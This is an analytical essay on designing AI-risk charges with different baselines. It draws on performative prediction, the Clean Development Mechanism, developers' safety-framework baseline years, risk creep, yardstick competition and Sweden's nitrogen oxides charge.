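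The same two economists had already argued against that belief in *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which considered a public forecast of a market price. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their model as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the actual price and R describes how the market reacts. A forecast is correct if R returns it unchanged. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls, also in 1954. For example, if a candidate's vote share is 48% plus a fifth of the share that the polls predict, a forecast of 50% leads to a result of 58%, but a forecast of 60% comes true.

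The regulator's rate works like a published forecast. It is correct if the excess measured after developers respond to it leads back to the same rate. The rule above is continuous but not bounded, because the formula lets the rivals' risk fall below zero at rates above 5. If their risk stops at zero, the excess can never be more than 9, and a regulator with a g of 0.5 then has a solution, at a rate of 5.5. At that rate the rivals take no risk, and the developer, which still takes 9 units, owes 49.5, compared with 3 when g was 0.25. The theorem guarantees that a consistent rate exists, but it may be one that nobody would have chosen.

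Finding the solution is also difficult. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe them, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. He cites Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, in which the market reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect but never does if the forecast is slightly wrong. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that, under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

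Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for the regulator. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when nobody could have made a correct forecast in private. The two developers with interchangeable systems are trackers. If the regulator announced that neither would proceed and both believed it, neither would. But if they believed an announcement that both would proceed, both would, so the regulator would be choosing the outcome more than predicting it. His model also assumes a very large number of people who each have a negligible effect on the rest, which doesn't describe a few large AI companies well.

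### Correcting the rate year after year

A regulator that doesn't know how developers will react could start with any rate, measure the excess, correct the rate and repeat. Computer scientists have studied this procedure for machine-learning models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Users of such models often retrain them on the new data. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged.

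Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. β is the most that the slope of the error function can change for each unit of change in the data or the model. γ is the minimum curvature of that function, so a large γ means errors grow quickly as the model moves away from the best fit. The world's reaction to a new model must therefore be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best one. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

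If the regulator adopts whatever rate the latest data imply, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε must be below 1. In the example, ε is 2g, so g must be below 0.5, which matches the table. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the condition as the standard result.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that when ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to converge even if a solution exists. Suppose that the developer has only one rival, so that total risk is 19 − 2t, and that the regulator has a risk budget of 15. The regulator now sets the rate at 1 plus half the amount by which the total exceeds the budget. A rate of 1.5 satisfies this rule, but a regulator that starts at 1 moves to 2, then back to 1, and continues to alternate. Moving only halfway each time would take it straight to 1.5. Smaller steps would not help with the earlier rule at a g of 0.5, since the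 rate would still rise without limit, only more slowly.

Sudden reactions to a forecast can also make every possible forecast wrong. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. This could happen if a government banned a type of AI system whenever a regulator predicted that at least half of developers would release one, and every developer released one otherwise. A forecaster who keeps changing the forecast to match the last outcome would alternate between 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Developers' safety frameworks also rely on thresholds.

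Two assumptions behind the convergence result are doubtful for AI developers:

- **A stable reaction.** The same forecast must produce the same reaction whenever the forecaster makes it. A rate of 1 might have quite different effects in two successive years, because the value of taking risks changes as AI systems become more capable.
- **Plentiful data.** With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and they require ε to be below γ/(2β). In the example, g would have to be below 0.25, so even the first row of the table would fall just outside the guarantee. A regulator with a handful of developers to observe would have very little data.

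A stable value can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst possible choice and retraining leads directly to it. The regulator's rate of 1.5 is a milder case. It satisfies both rules above but leaves total risk at 16, over the budget of 15.

The process could be less stable with several regulators. The European Union and the United States, for instance, might each set a rate for their own developers and use the other's developers as the baseline. Suppose each regulator's next rate rises by 0.6 for every one-unit increase in its own current rate and by another 0.6 for every one-unit increase in the other's. If one regulator kept its rate fixed, the other's would settle. But when both adjust, the effects add up to 1.2 and both rates grow without limit. A regulator that tested its rule with the other's rate held fixed could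 miss this.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) derives a general condition for such networks. It uses a matrix of how strongly each participant can affect every other. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which the network as a whole eventually amplifies a disturbance. If it is below 1, there is a single equilibrium, and repeated adjustment leads to it. The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If four regulators formed a ring and each responded only to the next, with a strength of 0.8, their rates would converge. An older test that combines all the effects into a single number gives 1.6 for this ring and so can't confirm that it is stable. Above 1, the paper shows only that some networks fail, so a regulator that found a value of 1.2 would have no guarantee of convergence, though the rates could still converge.

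### How the Clean Development Mechanism left out climate policies

Climate policy offers a precedent for leaving a policy out of a baseline. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions below a baseline. The baseline had to reflect national policies, which gave governments a reason to avoid policies that cut emissions. If a country subsidised wind power, new wind farms might have been built without the CDM, and so would not have qualified for credits.

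The CDM Executive Board's *Clarifications on the consideration of national and/or sectoral policies and circumstances* tried to remove this incentive. Policies that favoured cleaner technologies and took effect after November 11, 2001, "need not be taken into account", so a project could use a baseline in which they didn't exist. Projects had to leave out policies that favoured dirtier technologies if they took effect after December 11, 1997. Otherwise, the Board's *The application of E+/E- policies in the assessment of additionality* explains, governments could have used new policies to create artificial baselines. An early draft from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, described the baseline for cleaner policies as what would have happened without either the policy or the CDM.

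The rule made the baselines less accurate. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) concluded that the rule probably led to too many credits. Project developers could leave a subsidy out of the accounts of a project that was profitable because of it, then claim that the project needed the CDM. Baselines that left out the policy also overstated what emissions would have been. Cames and colleagues judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver cuts that were both additional and correctly measured, but that figure reflects all the mechanism's weaknesses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy rule.

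Even so, some bad incentives remained. Governments had a reason to keep fossil-fuel subsidies from before 1997, because these still counted in the baseline. Carbon Market Watch's *Fresh food for thought needed to control additionality related to national policies* (2010) reports that several Chinese wind projects failed to qualify in 2009 on the argument that China had lowered its guaranteed prices for wind power to make them eligible. Cames and colleagues cite a statistical analysis that also gave reason to suspect this but didn't establish whether it was true.

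It was also hard to calculate what would have happened without a policy. Evaluators can subtract a direct payment fairly easily. But the CDM Executive Board noted that a mandatory efficiency standard for new buildings involves no payment and may change the costs of both the project and its alternatives. In 2013 the board agreed to pursue a compromise under which projects could ignore a new clean policy for its first seven years if they showed they needed the CDM. By 2016 it had still not revised its rules. Two studies that Cames and colleagues discuss, by Spalding-Fecher and by Schneider and colleagues, concluded that excess credits were a greater danger than bad incentives. Governments often have other reasons to support renewable energy, such as cleaner air and jobs, so they would probably have adopted many of these policies anyway.

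### Three ways to set the rate and the baseline

A regulator of AI developers could solve for the rate and the baseline together, publish a schedule of rates instead of a single one, or calculate the baseline as if there were no charge. The choice depends on which question the regulator wants to answer. The figures below are for the developer at 9, with g set to 0.25.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Rate | Baseline | Developer's bill |
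|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for both together | Which rate and baseline are consistent with each other? | 1.5 | 7 | pays 3 |
| Publish a schedule | What would a developer owe in each situation? | 1.5, once conduct settles | 7 | pays 3 |
| No-charge baseline | How does the developer compare with rivals that face no charge? | 0.75 | 10 | receives 0.75 |

Solving for the rate and the baseline together is the most direct approach, but the regulator has to know how rivals would respond to rates it has never charged. If it believed that their risk was 10 − 2t when it was really 10 − t, it would set a rate of 1.5 and bill the developer for 2 units of excess risk, when the true excess at that rate would be only 0.5. A regulator with a risk budget can choose the rate without knowing the baseline, by finding the rate that brings total risk to the budget. With a budget of 15 and one rival whose risk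 really is 10 − 2t, that rate is 2. The rival then takes 6 units and the developer takes 9, so the developer pays 6 for its 3 units of excess. The regulator still has to know how the rival would respond, or find the rate by trial and error.

With a schedule, the regulator publishes the rule itself and leaves developers to forecast where the rate will settle. The schedule also changes what an extra unit of risk costs. If the developer took 10 units instead of 9, the rate would settle at 2, the rivals would fall to 6, and the bill would rise from 3 to 8. The extra unit would cost 5, although the rate never exceeds 2. Unlike in the earlier models, a developer can move its own baseline, because its risk raises the rate and the higher rate makes its rivals safer. This is a strong incentive for caution, but a developer that looked only at the published rate would miss most of it.

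The no-charge baseline removes the circularity. The rivals' uncharged conduct is 10 whatever the rate, so the rule gives a rate of 1 − g and has exactly one solution for every g. But the regulator can observe that conduct only before the charge begins, when developers that expect the charge might raise their risk. In later years it would have to estimate what the rivals would have done without the charge, much as the CDM's evaluators had to imagine countries without their climate policies.

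This baseline also gives out too many credits, as the CDM's did. If the regulator used 10 as everybody's baseline and charged a rate of 3, each rival at 4 would receive 18, and the developer at 9 would receive 3 for doing what it would have done anyway. At a rate of 1.5, the developer is 2 units above its rivals' actual risk but 1 unit below the risk they would take without the charge. This 3-unit difference comes entirely from the rivals cutting their risk in response to the charge, yet it turns the developer's bill into a credit.

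## Does tying the baseline to a date break the circle?

Each year, a regulator that uses the no-charge baseline has to imagine an industry that has never faced a charge. It could instead take its baseline from the past. A frozen baseline compares every new AI model with the world of one fixed year, such as 2023. A rolling baseline compares each model with the models already released when it came out.

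*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga, draws nearly the same distinction. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that they did not consistently say which baseline applied. This leaves some room for a company to test a model first and then pick the baseline that makes it look safer.

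### The year 2023 in Anthropic's policy

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of its six member companies and reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. Anthropic then judged its safeguards against a baseline that moves. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get information from a protected model that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Those tools improve every year, so the same leak could be serious in 2025 and minor in 2027 if other companies had made the information easy to find in the meantime.

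Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still mentions 2023, but only in a footnote. One of its thresholds covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The footnote gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. With that baseline, a rival's release of a model that could replace those specialists would not make Anthropic's next model count as less dangerous. But the date is only an example, and the threshold for known weapons has no date.

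Version 3.0, from February 2026, also used a historical period to define automated AI research. As Anthropic quotes it, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.4 no longer names the years. Its test is whether progress has doubled compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. Anthropic decided that constant progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because AI might continue to offset a slowdown elsewhere without speeding up the overall trend.

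OpenAI's baseline for biological weapons is also fixed at 2021, whereas Microsoft, Meta and Amazon use baselines that change over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's baseline includes other companies' frontier models.

### What a frozen baseline changes

In the earlier model, the cautious developer chooses a risk level of 3 and the bold one chooses 9 when an extra unit of risk costs 1. If the regulator gives each a frozen baseline of 5, the cautious developer receives 2 and the bold one pays 4. Under a gross charge, they would pay 3 and 9.

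Developers behave the same under a charge with a frozen baseline as under the relative charge, because neither baseline changes what an extra unit of risk costs. But freezing the baseline removes all three circles, because its definition doesn't mention rivals, developers don't have to predict each other's conduct, and the regulator can change the rate without changing the baseline.

Freezing the baselines also makes the payments more informative. When each developer's baseline was its rivals' average, the payments always added up to zero. With frozen baselines, the net payment is the rate times the difference between total risk and the sum of the baselines. If the regulator chooses baselines that add up to its risk budget, in this case 10, a net payment of 2 at a rate of 1 means the industry is 2 units over budget. At a rate of 2, the developers choose risk levels of 2 and 8. One receives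 6, the other pays 6, and the net payment is zero because total risk has fallen to the budget. The net payment measures the gap between risk and budget only if total risk is the sum of the developers' individual risks, as it is in this model.

However, a frozen baseline ignores whether a developer is replaceable, and accounting for that was the main attraction of a counterfactual charge. In the model of three developers with overlapping risks, each added 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Compared with a past world in which nobody could build such a system, each adds 72 points, the same as under a gross charge.

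Like a gross charge, a frozen baseline stops two developers with interchangeable systems from both proceeding without owing anything. But it would also make a domestic developer hold back to no effect if a foreign one beyond the regulator's reach proceeded anyway.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar objection to what it calls static historical standards. It credits them with consistency and clear benchmarks but warns that they could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. It adds that developers might be unable to keep to static standards unless there are also industry-wide or international ones. The Forum represents companies that would face this handicap, but its objection is reasonable when the standard is a voluntary promise. The objection is much weaker against a charge that all the competitors have to pay.

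Newcomers are a harder problem for a charge. A company founded in 2026 had no conduct in 2023. If the regulator gave it a baseline of 5, anybody could register a company, do nothing dangerous and collect 5 a year. If the regulator gave it a baseline of zero, the newcomer would pay the full charge while an older competitor with the same conduct paid 5 less. Refusing to pay credits to companies below their baselines would stop people from registering empty companies, but it would also remove the cautious developer's reason to go below its baseline.

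### Who picks the year?

If a charge rises by the same amount for every unit of risk, the choice of baseline year affects only how much developers pay. But when safeguards are required above a threshold, the year can determine whether a model needs them at all. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success with a new model, and would have had a 5% chance with the tools of 2021, 10% with those of 2023 and 25% with today's. If the threshold is an increase of 15 percentage points, the model needs safeguards when measured against the 2021 or 2023 baseline, but not against today's.

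A company that writes its own policy can also change the baseline year later. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and reworded one of its thresholds in three of the four revisions. The changes may well have been improvements, and Anthropic published all of them. But a baseline in such a document stays fixed only as long as the company wants it to. The Frontier Model Forum presents periodic review as a strength of such frameworks because it lets companies adjust to changes in overall risk and in society's tolerance for risk.

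A regulator could make the date binding, but announcing it in advance would encourage developers to take more risk in the baseline year. Suppose the regulator says that next year's conduct will determine each developer's baseline for a charge of 1 per unit that lasts five years. Each extra unit of risk a developer takes next year saves it 1 in each of those five years, or 5 in total. The two developers would normally take 4 and 10 units. Now each adds risk until the last unit costs it 5, so they take 9 and 15.

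Total risk in the baseline year therefore rises from 14 to 24. The charge then reduces annual risk from 14 to 12 for five years, a total of 10 units, which only offsets the 10 units the announcement added. In this model, the increase and the reductions always cancel out if developers value future savings as much as present ones, because a charge of t for N years lowers each developer's risk by t in each of those years but first raises it by N × t. The regulator would also have to pay each developer 6 a year for being safer than it was in the baseline year.

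Choosing a year that has already ended prevents this, since nobody can make 2023 more dangerous now, though developers can still argue about how dangerous it was. If the regulator has to use a future year, it could give every developer the same baseline, equal to the industry's average. With ten developers, each could then raise its baseline by only a tenth of a unit for every unit of risk it added. The announcement would add half a unit of risk per developer, or 5 units in total, and the charge would later remove 50.

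### A world without recent AI

A baseline from 2023 also becomes less relevant as the world changes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats evolve, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment might raise the risk of a biological attack from 1 point in 2023 to 3, and a new AI model might then raise it to 4. The risk has risen by 3 points since 2023, but the developer added only one of them. If better vaccines had instead lowered the risk to zero before the model raised it to 1, the developer would appear to have added nothing.

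The regulator could avoid this by holding AI at its 2023 level in the baseline while letting the rest of the world change. Anthropic's footnote can be read this way, since it describes a world with access only to the AI models of 2023, not the world as it was in 2023. The baseline would then be how dangerous today's world would be if AI had stopped improving that year. Rivals' current conduct still wouldn't affect it, so the circle would not return. But the regulator would have to estimate the baseline rather than take it from the historical record, and the estimate would become less certain every year, because AI also influences the medicine, computer security and laboratory equipment that were supposed to represent change outside AI.

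Tying the baseline to a date makes uplift trials harder to run. In such a trial, researchers ask one group to attempt a task with an AI model and a comparison group to attempt it without the model. The uplift is the difference in their success. With a 2023 baseline, the comparison group should have only the AI tools available that year. But search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text, companies withdraw old models, and some participants will have learned part of what they know from newer chatbots.

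Suppose 10% of people would succeed with the tools of 2023 and 40% succeed with the new model. The true uplift is 30 percentage points. If newer AI has raised the comparison group's success rate to 25%, the trial will measure an uplift of only 15 points. The baseline is still labelled 2023, but it is now halfway to the new model's success rate, which makes the new model look safer than it is.

Researchers could supply archived models and block everything else, though they can't remove what participants have already learned. They could also reuse results from a comparison group that did the task in 2023, but then they wouldn't be assigning people to the two groups at random, so any difference in skill or motivation could look like uplift. A regulator that wanted to use 2023 as a baseline for decades would need to have stored models, tasks and results from that year.

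For loss of control, the baseline is easier to reconstruct, because the AI systems of a sufficiently early year presumably posed almost no risk. But setting the baseline at zero means charging each developer for all the risk it creates, which is a gross charge.

### Small steps and many developers

A rolling baseline avoids most of these difficulties, because researchers can compare a new model with the tools people actually have. The definition also stops being circular, because the baseline for the tenth model is the nine released before it, which its developer can't change. The Frontier Model Forum considers the main advantage of what it calls marginal risk assessments to be that they can respond to changing risks.

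The regulator would still have to decide which models count towards the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether a baseline with current AI systems should include the company's own systems or only its competitors', and how to treat systems that competitors were expected to release. Counting expected releases would bring the circle back, since each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A rolling baseline therefore works only if it excludes models that developers have announced but not released.

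If the regulator charges each newcomer for all the risk it adds when it enters, the charges cover the total risk. Suppose the three developers with overlapping risks enter the industry one after another. The first adds 72 percentage points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, which add up to the total of 89.28. But the first pays 25 times as much as the third for the same conduct. This might slow the race, because every developer would rather let another go first, but once one has entered, the rest pay much less to follow. If the first later closes down, the other two together create a risk of 86.4 points but have paid for only 17.28.

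Safety frameworks test whether a model adds too much risk but don't charge for the risk it adds, so a developer pays nothing for an increase below the limit. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk from all earlier models. Total risk can then rise by 4 percentage points a year while every model passes. Overlap between the models doesn't reduce this figure, because each model's 0.1 points already exclude any risk that earlier models created.

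This gradual increase is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Ziosi and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heated water, and Chen and Alaga warn that individual models may appear safe while their cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Forum also notes that an irresponsible company could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone. If the first model alone raised the risk by 3 points, a second model that made nothing new possible would pass the test, though it would have failed a month earlier.

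A frozen baseline prevents only one of the two ways to reach the 4 points. In the first, each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, so that the fortieth alone carries a risk of 4 points. Every step passes when the baseline is the previous model, but with a frozen baseline, the second model would already exceed 0.1 points. In the second, forty separate models each carry an independent risk of 0.1%. Each passes because it adds only 0.1 points to the risk in the world of 2023, so only a limit on the total would prevent their combined risk of about 3.9%.

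The first pattern is also easy to exploit. A developer whose next model would add 0.4 points could release the same improvement in four stages, one every three months, and pass each time. A limit per release restricts the size of each step but not how fast the developer progresses over the year. Under an annual limit, a developer gains no advantage by dividing a step into smaller ones. But if ten developers each have an annual limit of 0.4 points, the total can still rise by 4 points a year.

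Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in deciding when to test its models. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required comprehensive testing if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If each new model doubled effective compute, the second would reach that threshold, but no model would ever reach it if each were compared only with the one immediately before. The other criterion was six months' worth of accumulated improvements since the last comprehensive test, which prevented a developer from avoiding tests by improving its models slowly. These rules determined only when Anthropic ran its tests, but a regulator could apply the same method to risk by adding up all the increases since its last full assessment.

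Risk creep is worse when limits are stated as percentages. If each release may increase the existing risk by 5%, forty releases can multiply it by seven, and the permitted increase grows each time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

The proposals for fixing rolling baselines are modest. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Preparing for that requires somebody to measure total risk, which a test of individual models doesn't do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards to make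 this possible. If everyone kept that promise, standards would stop falling, but any common standard would satisfy it, as with two developers that copy each other.

### A baseline that falls on schedule

A declining reference path is a compromise between the two. The regulator sets a baseline for each future year in advance and lowers it over time. Like a frozen baseline, the path does not depend on what developers do later, but it isn't tied forever to the conditions of a single year.

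Lowering the baseline alone does not reduce risk. Suppose each developer's baseline falls from 6 to 3 over four years and the rate stays at 1. The cautious developer still takes 3 units of risk each year and the bold one 9, because an extra unit still costs 1. Their payments do change. In the first year the cautious developer receives 3 and the bold one pays 3, while in the fourth the cautious one owes nothing and the bold one pays 6. That net payment of 6 matches the industry's excess over the budget, which has fallen to 6 units. To meet the budget, the regulator has to raise the rate as well.

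| Year | Baseline for each developer | Risk budget | Rate needed | Cautious and bold developers' risk | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 3 and 9 | −3 and 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 and 8 | −6 and 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 and 7 | −9 and 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 and 6 | −12 and 12 |

A path is more useful as a binding limit on the whole industry. Developers can't gain more room under such a limit by splitting a release into smaller steps or founding another company. The limit could allow risk to rise a little each year and still prevent the unlimited growth that a rolling baseline permits. But it leaves open how developers should share the allowed risk. Equal baselines favour cautious developers, while baselines in proportion to past risk would reward those that took more of it.

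The regulator can allow for outside changes if it sets the rules for adjusting the baseline in advance. For example, it could specify how the baseline will move if the cost of making DNA falls by half. This avoids the circularity as long as developers cannot influence what triggers the adjustment. The cost of making DNA probably meets this condition for now, but the average capability of AI models does not.

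The regulator also has to keep to the path after developers miss it. Under pressure, it might relax next year's baseline for a developer that exceeded this year's. Suppose it raises next year's baseline by half of the developer's excess over the published path. At a rate of 1, an extra unit of risk then costs the bold developer 1 this year but saves it 0.5 next year, so the developer raises its risk from 9 to 9.5. If the regulator adds the whole excess, an extra unit costs nothing overall, and the bold developer returns to 10, the risk it would take without any charge. Developers will change their conduct if they merely expect this leniency, so a regulator that intends to keep to its path may still fail if they don't believe it will.

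## Can a regulator build a sound baseline from rivals' conduct?

To publish a baseline years in advance, a regulator has to judge how safe a developer could reasonably be, and developers know far more about this than it does. The regulator can estimate it from what the developer's rivals achieve. Economists have recommended this method for regulated monopolies since the 1980s, and in their standard model it causes no problems that each firm's baseline depends on how the others perform.

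### Yardstick competition

A water company without competitors has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator lets it charge whatever the water costs to supply. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies instead of its own.

In an example with invented numbers, every water company starts with a cost of 10 per unit. A company can lower this cost by x if it spends x² on better equipment, and its customers buy 14 − p units at a price of p. The regulator sets each company's price at the average unit cost of the others. It also pays each company a lump sum equal to the others' average spending on equipment.

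A company can't change its own price, so it keeps everything it saves. Lowering the unit cost slightly further saves that amount on each of the 14 − p units, and the equipment costs 2x times the same amount. The company therefore stops when 2x equals 14 − p. Its unit cost c is 10 − x, so

c = 3 + ½·p

where p is the others' average cost. Each company follows the others halfway, as the two developers did under the squared penalty, so there is again only one solution. If all the companies start at 10, their costs fall to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and approach 6.

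This is also the efficient cost. At a unit cost of 6, each company sells 8 units, so a small further reduction would cost as much as it saved. The price covers the unit cost and the lump sum covers the 16 spent on equipment, so the companies break even.

The companies have to be comparable for this to work. Shleifer extends the mechanism to companies with observable differences and likens it to the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals according to groups of diagnoses. The companies must also act separately, because together they could agree not to cut costs. And the regulator has to keep its word, so if a company with a cost of 9 receives a price of 6, the regulator must let it lose money.

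The relative charge on the cautious and bold developers was a yardstick of this kind. A water company's saving is also society's saving, so a regulator can find the efficient cost just by comparing companies. But an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the developer that caused it. Comparing developers can show how cheaply they can reduce risk, but the regulator still has to work out how much harm a unit of risk does and set the rate to match.

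### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden has charged large combustion plants for nitrogen oxides, which acidify soil, since 1992. Under the Swedish Code of Statutes' *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990), operators pay 50 kronor per kilogram for each boiler, gas turbine or engine that produces at least 25 gigawatt hours of useful energy a year. The rate was originally 40 kronor and rose to 50 in 2008. The state keeps enough to cover its administrative costs and returns the rest to the operators in proportion to the energy they produce. Leaving those costs aside, each plant's net payment is

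rate × its energy × (its emissions per unit of energy − the average emissions per unit of energy)

For example, three plants might each produce 100 gigawatt hours and emit 10, 20 and 30 tonnes. They pay 0.5, 1 and 1.5 million kronor, and each gets 1 million back. The cleanest plant gains half a million, the middle one breaks even, and the dirtiest loses half a million.

The OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* explains the refund as a way to avoid distorting competition. Measuring emissions was so expensive that the charge could reasonably cover only large plants, which would have been at a disadvantage against smaller ones without a refund. The OECD judges the charge very effective at reducing emissions per unit of energy. *Emission efficiency and the Swedish charge and refund system for nitrogen oxides*, a study of 272 firms between 1992 and 2013, found that both the real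 level of the charge and the 2008 increase lowered emissions per unit of energy by a statistically significant amount. New equipment probably explains part of this, since *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the scheme significantly affected firms' adoption of technologies that clean the exhaust after combustion.

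These results concern emissions per unit of energy, which can fall while total emissions rise. The IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge* lists reduced energy output among the charge's aims, but the refund works against that aim. In the example, producing an extra gigawatt hour costs the cleanest plant 5,000 kronor in charges but raises its refund by about 8,300, a net gain of about 3,300 kronor from the scheme.

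For AI, a regulator would have to choose something to divide the risk by. If it used the number of users, a developer that doubled both its risk and its users would look no more dangerous than before. A model that a company uses only internally has hardly any users, yet could still escape the company's control.

The Swedish average also includes the plant's own emissions, unlike the average in Shleifer's mechanism. A plant that produces a third of the energy gets back a third of every krona it pays, so an extra kilogram costs it 33 kronor instead of 50. Among 272 firms of equal size, each would get back less than 20 öre of the 50 kronor. The difference is negligible in Sweden but would matter in an industry with three developers, where the regulator should leave each developer out of the average used as its baseline.

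Sweden's measurement rules are easier to copy. Operators that don't measure continuously have to assume 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per megajoule of fuel, which is expensive for a cleaner plant. If approved equipment stops recording, operators may fill a limited gap in the data with one and a half times the emissions measured under comparable conditions. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, an accredited laboratory takes measurements to check each plant's equipment at least once a year, and the agency can correct charges and refunds for up to six years. A regulator of AI developers could likewise use a pessimistic estimate for any developer that had not tested its model properly, so that leaving a risk unmeasured would no longer save the developer money.

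### When good conduct tightens next year's baseline

Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after the factory exceeded it, so managers learned not to exceed it by much. Martin Weitzman analysed this ratchet effect in 1980. A regulator would create the same incentive if it based each developer's baseline on that developer's own record.

Suppose the regulator charges 1 for every unit of risk above the baseline, and each year moves the baseline halfway to the developer's latest level of risk. A developer that takes one unit less risk for a year saves 1 immediately. But its baseline is then lower by ½ the next year, by ¼ the year after, and so on. If the developer discounts future payments at 10% a year, these later losses amount to 0.83, so it keeps only 0.17 of its saving. More generally, the incentive that remains is

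rate × d / (d + s)

where d is the discount rate and s is the share of the gap that the regulator closes each year. The cautious developer would reduce its risk from 4 to 3.83 instead of 3. To have the effect of a charge of 1, the regulator would need a rate of 6.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole extended the analysis in 1985 to planners who learn a firm's ability from its performance and can't promise to ignore it later. A capable firm may then hide its ability by performing like a weaker one. For example, a developer that discovered how to match OpenAI's new monitoring with a quarter of the computing power would have a reason to keep quiet if it expected the regulator to respond by demanding more monitoring.

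A yardstick mostly removes this problem, because a developer's own record doesn't affect its baseline. The problem partly returns if next year's baseline is this year's average for the whole industry, because with three developers, a third of each one's improvement tightens its own baseline. It also returns if the regulator tightens every baseline as soon as one developer shows that a higher standard is possible.

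### A yardstick with three to ten developers

Comparing developers is harder than comparing hospitals. A patient's diagnosis is largely outside the hospital's control, so it makes sense to adjust for it. The most obvious difference between AI developers is how capable their models are. Developers choose this, and it is one of the main sources of the risk, so a regulator that adjusted for it would excuse the conduct it was supposed to charge for.

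In a small industry, each baseline also depends on only a few companies. In the earlier example of three developers with risk levels of 2, 5 and 8, the middle one has a baseline of 5 and owes nothing. If the most dangerous developer leaves the market, the middle one's baseline falls to 2 and it owes 3, although its own conduct has not changed. The middle developer therefore has a reason to want its most dangerous rival to stay, even though the rival's departure would make the world safer.

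The yardstick would even penalise developers for helping each other. If the safest developer shares a technique that lowers each rival's risk by 2, total risk falls by 4. But its own baseline falls from 6.5 to 4.5, so it would earn 2 more in credits by keeping the technique secret. Under a gross charge or a frozen baseline, sharing would not affect its bill. With 272 developers of similar size, the penalty for helping one rival would be almost nothing, but with three it would be half the reduction in that rival's risk. I think this is a serious flaw, since safety techniques are among the few things that competing developers have good reason to share.

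Collusion would also be easier. The cautious and bold developers would each gain ½ by agreeing to return to risk levels of 4 and 10, because the gap between them, and therefore the payment, would stay at 6. Each could gain another ½ by secretly breaking the agreement, but two companies can watch each other much more easily than 272 can.

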